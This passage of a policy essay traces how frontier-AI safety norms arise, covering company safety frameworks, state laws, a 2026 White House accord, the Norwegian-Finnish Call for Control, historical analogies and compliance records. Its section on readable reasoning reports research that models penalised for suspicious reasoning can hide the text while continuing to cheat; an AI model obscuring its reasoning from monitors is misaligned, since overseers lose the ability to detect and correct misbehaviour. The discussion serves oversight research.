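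Legislators then began to require these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The passage METR quotes requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols.

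The important change in California was that companies must now comply with their own frameworks. A company that departed from its policy in 2024 risked embarrassment, but now it can be breaking the law. But companies still write most of the content themselves, and one that promises less has less to comply with. The law could therefore make companies follow their frameworks more closely and be more cautious about what they put in them.

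The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific about what a framework must contain. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without that last requirement, a company could keep a framework after its models had passed every threshold, and nothing in it would trigger new safeguards.

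### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Some norms concern how developers train a model. Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and people or automated monitors can check this text for signs of cheating or sabotage that the answer doesn't reveal. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several outside bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, published an appeal to preserve this ability. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), called it fragile and asked developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

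Training is one threat to the readability of a model's reasoning. An automated grader, often another AI model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees the written reasoning, it can reward reasoning that looks good. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could remove the suspicious text without stopping the misbehaviour. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning, even though it might make a model look safer.

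OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides its models' written reasoning from its automated graders. This removes direct training pressure on the reasoning, but indirect pressure remains. The same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can change how it reasons.

Other developers' statements only partly match OpenAI's. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said that it had not applied its usual character training, which shapes a model's personality and manner, to the model's thinking. That is narrower than a rule about graders. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language in its reasoning, because the model tended to mix them. DeepSeek reported that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. Developers can evidently agree that reasoning should be readable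 but disagree about whether to train it.

This makes the norm a good example of company staff acting first but a weak example of a settled norm. The appeal came mostly from researchers who knew one another's work, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's point about shared professional ideas, and they signed as researchers without committing their employers. DeepSeek did explain its choice, but its paper came out six months before the appeal, so it wasn't responding to an expectation. Outsiders also can't check what a grader is given during training unless the developer gives them access, so they otherwise have to take the developer's word.

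### How competitors coordinate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's reports compare members' practices and supply a common vocabulary, which makes it easier for staff at one company to see that another does less. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer finds a weakness that affects other companies' models, it can warn them without publishing the details.

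Competition law limits which norms leading AI companies can set by agreement. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, but they treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output much more severely. A common format for safety tests is therefore fairly easy to defend, but a promise among rivals to delay their next models is much harder to defend because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

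A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law did not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

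Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that would give them an anti-competitive "moat". Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

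Companies can reduce the legal risk by making promises separately. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators. The term seems to mean people from independent organisations who work inside the company for some time, unlike testers who receive a finished model shortly before its release. They could, for example, check whether graders see a model's reasoning. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon pledged to match the commitment. Neither company needed the other's agreement, but each could still be criticised for backing out.

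The companies coordinated in private as well as in public. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay. The pledge therefore came during talks among the three companies, though it looked like one company's initiative.

### The White House accord

The standards body grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs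 expensive computing power and highly paid staff.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the plan and told Trump so in a mid-August call that Trump had suggested, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper summarising a report by Politico. Senior administration officials had taken up the FINRA model by then. The administration was also considering a looser alternative from Trump's adviser David Sacks, a voluntary association like the one that represents Hollywood studios. Elon Musk favoured that approach. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

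Zuckerberg then wrote his own text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the White House accord to a conversation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. The two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg consulted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped to gather support, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump on 29 September. Politico's sources also called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). All of this rests on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two newsrooms reached much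 the same account.

The one-page accord has four layers of control. First, the company is to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the model doesn't hack into other systems. The internal team, outside evaluator and board committee then check this work, and the committee oversees fixes for any problems.

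Six executives signed the accord for their companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting with Trump, but neither company signed, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also reports. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have safety frameworks, so the missing signatures do not show that they reject outside testing.

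The accord allows for its measures to eventually become part of "laws or regulations", and the signatories promise to carry them out regardless (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). People at the White House that day disagreed about how much remained to be done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

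The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, and the White House announced dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government has begun to supervise the schedule, but the companies still choose their own auditors and write their own standards.

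The accord is strong evidence that a company executive can draft a norm that the American government then announces as its own. It's weaker evidence that Zuckerberg changed the policy, because Trump already disliked regulation and Sacks had proposed something voluntary before the dinner. Zuckerberg may have supplied a convenient text for a decision that the president was likely to make anyway. Who wrote the text still affected its content. Hassabis's rival proposal was for one organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, whereas under the accord each company hires an auditor to check its own controls.

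The episode also complicates the idea that companies lead because they build the systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all train frontier models and wanted a common standards body, but Meta's chief executive disagreed, and his text became the accord. His access to the president seems to have mattered more than Meta's experience in testing models.

A company's signature on a set of principles does not show who wrote them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft later signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted the principles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Several of the same companies signed two voluntary texts within about two months, one drafted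 by an industry executive and one by an outside body.

### Did the companies only anticipate regulation?

Critics of this view can accept most of this history and still argue that states lead. Companies often regulate themselves because they expect a law if they don't. Political scientists call this acting in the "shadow of hierarchy". In a 2008 study of industrial self-regulation in Europe, Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that a credible threat of legislation was an important reason companies adopted it. If the same is true of frontier AI, a company that acts before any law exists may still be responding to a government.

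Dates can test part of this argument. They show who took a public step first, though not what executives expected in private.

| Practice | Early step by companies | Early step by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI let outside evaluators test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. | In July 2023 the White House obtained promises of external testing from seven companies. |
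| Safety frameworks | Anthropic published the first in September 2023. | In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. |
| Readable reasoning | Researchers at several developers appealed for it in July 2025. | No government is known to have demanded it earlier. |
| The four layers of the White House accord | Zuckerberg circulated a draft in September 2026. | In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release. |

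Outside testing fits the company view fairly well. OpenAI let the group that later became METR test GPT-4 when no government had required it. The White House then asked more companies to commit to outside testing, which at least one of them had already done.

The history of the frameworks is more mixed. Anthropic published its policy before the British request but after the British government announced its summit in June 2023, so it knew that officials would soon ask about safety. OpenAI published its framework in December, after the request. In the same month, European negotiators agreed that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. In February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, a California senator introduced a bill that would have required a written safety protocol. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but any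 developer could see that a legal duty was possible.

The largest increase in published frameworks came after the Seoul summit, where governments gathered the companies and the companies accepted a deadline for publishing. The Frontier Model Forum says more than a dozen firms published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments. Imitation probably explains the earliest frameworks better than the later ones. Without the summits, Naver or G42 might never have published one.

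The expectation of regulation doesn't explain what companies put in their frameworks, though. A company that expects some law on AI safety could respond with an ethics board, an insurance scheme or a promise to publish its training data. Most of the frameworks instead used thresholds that trigger safeguards, and officials in California and Brussels later worked with that idea. Governments strongly influenced how many companies adopted a framework and whether they had to follow it, but had much less influence on the basic design.

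If the anticipation argument is right, companies should also do less when the threat of regulation recedes. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate is consistent with this, although the company also feared falling behind competitors. The accord is harder to fit into the argument. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes Trump's June order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and the accord as a move in the other direction. Critics of the company view are therefore right that the government acted first. But Zuckerberg was trying to influence future regulation rather than adjust to regulation he expected.

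Neither account easily explains METR's role. It trained no frontier models and could not compel anyone, yet it proposed the safety framework before any company had published one. If Anthropic mainly put METR's idea into practice, the company still deserves credit for acting first, but an outside group designed much of what other developers, and later legislators, copied.

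## The view that weaker states and outsiders can set the norms

A third view is that outsiders such as METR shape norms fairly often. Those who take up a problem early can set the standard for acceptable conduct, which powerful actors later accept because holding out has become embarrassing. The more careful defenders of this view accept that great powers usually win the bargaining, but argue that campaigners and smaller states often decide what the bargaining is about.

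The history of votes for women supports this view. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were among the first countries to let women vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink used women's suffrage and the laws of war to explain how a norm can spread without a great power's support. Their 1998 article divides the process into three stages.

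A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, the people or bodies that campaign for it, persuade some states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, so he had to convince commanders who regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and a way of describing the problem that makes the old practice look wrong.

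Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Before that point, governments usually adopt the norm because their own citizens demand it, but afterwards they adopt it even without a domestic campaign. Other states praise those that join and criticise, or sometimes sanction, those that don't. Governments want to look legitimate and to belong among their peers, and Finnemore and Sikkink think leaders also want to think well of themselves.

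In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. For example, hardly anyone now argues about whether women should vote. Professional training helps norms reach this stage, as when armies teach new soldiers the laws of war.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted a norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, and then spread to some 48 more in twenty years. Reaching the tipping point also requires some, but not all, of the critical states to adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state, or if the state's moral standing influences others, as South Africa's did under Nelson Mandela.

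The estimate is rough. Finnemore and Sikkink said that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They also took the figure from norms that succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many others reached a third of states and stalled.

### The landmine ban

The best modern example supporting this view is the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which middle powers and campaigners produced without the United States, Russia or China. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. A 1996 review conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so any government there could block a ban, and the governments agreed only on tighter restrictions on mines.

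That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted the text and Norway hosted the final negotiations, under rules that allowed a vote if consensus failed. By May 1997 about sixty states supported a ban, again roughly a third. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came round that summer. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and a long transition period. The other governments refused and it stayed out. (At the Delhi summit on AI in 2026, by contrast, the organisers changed the text to keep the Americans in.)

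In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and more than 160 states eventually joined. Members destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though the end of several wars and mine clearance, much of it funded by the United States, also helped. Open trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, even among states outside the treaty, which is the best evidence that the norm influenced states that had not accepted it.

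The absence of the largest military powers still weakened the treaty. Russia, which never joined, laid mines on a vast scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States agreed in 2024 to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which belonged to the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They argued that they couldn't give up a weapon that Russia would use against them.

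An AI norm would probably depend even more than the mine ban on whether the major powers join. Each state that joined the mine ban destroyed its own mines, so the treaty did some good however many states stayed out. But a country that trains no frontier models has no dangerous ones to remove when it signs a declaration. By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, the United States and China are critical to almost any norm about how developers train frontier models, and most other countries are not.

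### The Brussels effect

Governments can sometimes change how foreign companies behave without persuading the companies' home governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the argument in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies that want to sell in the European Union have to follow its rules. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, they follow those rules everywhere. Having paid to comply, they may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors at home.

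For example, the European Union required many portable devices to use the same charging port, and Apple changed the port on iPhones in other markets too.

Bradford sets five conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies won't give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others.
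- The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Investors can take their capital to another country, but European consumers stay in Europe.
- Companies can't cheaply divide their production between markets.

Frontier AI meets the third and fourth conditions fairly clearly. The AI Act covers a general-purpose model on the European market wherever its developer trained it, and the European Commission can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. The fifth condition holds only for some norms. If a developer tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons so that it can sell the model in Europe, it also has the results for every other market. But a company can easily release a model elsewhere first, or leave Europe out. In 2024 Meta excluded users based in the European Union from the licence for its Llama models that could interpret images,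 and blamed uncertainty about European regulation.

The Brussels effect is only partly evidence that weaker states can set norms. The European Union is an outsider in that it has few frontier developers, but it is a great power by Drezner's measure, which is market size. Norway and Kenya, with their much smaller markets, couldn't produce the same effect alone.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, tried to start a norm in the way Finnemore and Sikkink describe. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports Støre as saying that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada would join. They used the United Nations as their organisational platform, while its annual gathering of leaders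 was under way in New York.

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has scientific expertise and access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

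The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

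| Norm | Supporters | What support meant | Share of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage, 1930 | 20 states | Changing the law | About a third |
| Landmine ban, May 1997 | About 60 states | Backing a treaty | About a third |
| Call for Control, 22 September 2026 | 21 states | Endorsing a statement | About a ninth |

A third of the UN's members would be 65 states, but the Call would have only about forty even if every EU country signed. Its supporters have also committed to much less than suffrage or the mine ban required. Hindustan Times notes that the text creates no agency or testing regime and doesn't define the thresholds. The leaders demand mandatory tests from companies but don't say who would make them mandatory. In Norway, Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, reported that experts described the Call as toothless, including the AI professor Morten Goodwin,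 who said it had no real power.

Most of the first demand is also familiar, because major developers already published safety frameworks and allowed outside testing. The leaders took these norms from companies and evaluators and asked for them to become compulsory. What they added was the proposal for an institution. If governments eventually build one over American objections, that will be strong evidence for this view.

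A declaration followed the Call on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. It cites the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork. Google, Meta and xAI are not on Canada's list of signatories.

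Critics made the same complaint about the Paris declaration as about the Call. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa said he had nothing against the text, but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Even so, two leading American developers agreed to a text with six governments, none of which could have ordered them to sign. The Call's supporters seem to have had more success with American companies than with the American government.

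### The United Nations and China's rival body

Weaker states have their greatest formal advantage in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits, and governments and other participants then discuss these summaries at the dialogue. It is scheduled to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States voted against them and lost by 117 votes to 2.

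The vote shows that a majority can create an institution that the leading AI power opposes. But the panel can't inspect models or issue rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its influence depends on whether governments and developers accept its description of the dangers. In September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel. The panel needs their help because they hold much of the evidence.

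Other governments have proposed stronger bodies. The Irish Times reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI, like the one for climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and a procedure and negotiate specific obligations later, so it is easy to join, but states may take years to agree on any obligations. Carney has suggested a "technology stability" body, apparently modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board writes standards that are not legally binding, and its members' regulators put them into practice.

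China's proposals began before the Call. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Premier Li Qiang announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, a few months before Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit. Chinese officials present the organisation largely as a way for poorer countries to share in AI's benefits, with cooperation on safety as one part.

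China needs weaker states to join its organisation, so it has to offer them something. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that countries should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Yet China didn't sign the Call. A UN institution like the one Støre and Stubb want might duplicate the one China hopes to host, and might also try to verify what Chinese developers do. Smaller states could gain from this competition if each side changes its plans to win their support, but they could also end up with two bodies and two sets of standards.

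The American government opposes both routes. The Irish Times quotes Kratsios as warning the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Pacing the Frontier

The outsiders include employees of the frontier developers. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for a pause.

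They addressed a government because they thought companies couldn't solve the problem alone, since any developer that slowed down would fall behind. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

More than 1,200 people soon signed, though their comments show they agreed on rather little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

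It is also debatable whether this was a campaign by outsiders. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and a company's chief executive can hardly be called powerless. It is fairer to describe most of the other signatories that way, since an ordinary researcher knows what a model can do but doesn't decide when it is released.

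The employees' statement did not persuade the government it addressed. In September Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The statement may have had more influence elsewhere. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had expressed. Amodei's essay probably prompted them more directly, but he had signed the employees' statement six weeks earlier, and the essay's title repeated the statement's central phrase. Finnemore and Sikkink would call the phrase a frame. "Pacing" sounds milder than "pausing", and people who disagree about whether to slow down can all support having the option.

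An earlier, more ambitious campaign has achieved less. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other prominent people called for an international agreement on clear and verifiable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of such an agreement.

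### Checking claims for the great powers

Middle powers might be able to help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, but neither is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models. A third country that both trusted could do the checking, and would then have some say over what the checks covered.

From 2007 Britain and Norway worked on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They developed an "information barrier", a device that measures a sealed object and shows only whether it passes. An AI evaluator could similarly report whether a model had passed an agreed test, without revealing the model's parameters or the details of any dangerous answers. The two countries announced closer cooperation on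 AI security and international governance in November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

Models are harder to inspect than warheads. The evaluator has to know that the model it tested is the one in use, but the developer can change it the next day. The evaluator also needs to be about as skilled as the developer, or it may miss what the model can do. Britain has much of this expertise in its AI Security Institute, but few other governments do, which is one reason the Call asks for trusted evaluation in every region.

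Neutral countries are also scarce. Norway and Britain belong to NATO. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates look more acceptable to China, but both signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026 (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative that Fu had already attacked as one of the "exclusive small circles" that make countries pick sides. A team from several countries, with South Africa or Kenya alongside Norway, might be easier for both sides to accept.

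More fundamentally, a broker can't make the parties want an agreement. In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and declined.

### Making market access conditional

Weaker states could instead try to enforce norms by restricting access to their markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify whole countries after checking that each one regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries. A simpler version would let a developer sell a frontier model in member countries only after an approved evaluator had tested it.

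The earlier example of two states and two rules shows how this could work. The strong state got 3 from rule A and 2 from rule B, and could get 2.5 by acting alone, so it refused B. Suppose a group of weaker states closes its markets to anyone who hasn't accepted B, which reduces the value of acting alone to 1.5. If the group commits first, the strong state does better by accepting B. But the group has to hold together, and its members have to convince the strong state that they would do without its models.

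### What could weaker states withhold?

Sceptics say that states without frontier developers have nothing to withhold. Reporter.gr reports that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI, and that many analysts expect a standards body to achieve little without the American and Chinese governments. The objection is partly right, but it holds for some assets more than others.

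Talent is the weakest of these sources of leverage for a government. American AI companies depend heavily on researchers who grew up in other countries, but a democracy can't forbid its scientists to emigrate. The researchers themselves have more leverage because they can quit, and a company would find it hard to replace several hundred of them at once. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did not threaten to quit.

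Sites for data centres are easier to withhold but easier to replace. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, is building a huge AI campus with American partners and could in principle insist on safety tests for any model that runs there. But it needs American export licences for the chips, other countries would gladly take the investment, and the largest training sites are in the United States.

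Chip-making equipment is very hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and it gets the optics from Zeiss in Germany. Both countries signed the Call. The US State Department admitted in its statement on the supply-chain agreement that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone". Yet the Dutch government has used its control of these machines mainly to restrict sales to China, largely at American urging, and never to make the United States accept a norm. ASML also uses American components, including light sources made in California, so the United States could retaliate. Chip makers would keep the machines they already have, so a ban would take years to have much effect. According to Anews, the Netherlands and Germany were expected to sign the supply-chain declaration in late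 November, and an open threat to withhold equipment would be hard to reconcile with signing it.

Access to consumers is the most usable of the four. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But a government that blocks a leading model hurts its own citizens and businesses and risks American retaliation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

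Italy has twice tried to set privacy norms for foreign AI companies. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. OpenAI wanted the Italian market enough to change its product, but DeepSeek apparently did not, and Italians could still download its open-weight models.

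## The view that early norms will not last, and the record of compliance

Sceptics expect frontier developers to treat most norms as DeepSeek treated Italy's privacy rules. They think a developer that would lose its lead over rivals by following a norm will rewrite the norm or quietly ignore it, and then it hardly matters whether a powerful state, a company or a campaigner wrote it first.

### Why companies might abandon a norm

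George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the classic version of this argument about treaties in 1996. They accepted that states comply with most of their agreements, but suspected that most agreements require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. States have more reason to cheat when an agreement requires a burdensome change, so high compliance rates for easy agreements are weak evidence of how states will behave under harder ones.

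A simple calculation shows how this could apply to AI companies. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units if outsiders caught it breaking a promise, and there is an even chance that they would. Its average loss from breaking the promise is then 5. If it openly changed the promise instead, everyone would notice, but people tend to forgive an open change more readily than a secret breach, so suppose it would lose 4. The developer will keep the promise if doing so means losing 3. If keeping it means losing 8, the developer will rewrite it, because that is the smallest of the three losses.

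Competition makes promises harder to keep, because a month's delay matters more when a rival is a month behind. Vague wording makes breaches harder to catch, since nobody can show that a company failed to take "appropriate" precautions. If outsiders can barely observe what a developer does, it may break a promise without rewriting it first.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged that companies' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that others can observe what an actor does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Voluntary commitments often fail the first requirement because outsiders cannot observe what the companies do.

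### The White House pledges of 2023

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They gave a company a point only if they found a document it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

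The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other ten companies.

Scores varied even more between commitments. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. The average score was 17 percent for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports are consistent only with 17 percent. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the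 US government.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence that they had complied. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, because the details could help a thief. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the low score on security which companies did little and which disclosed little of what they did.

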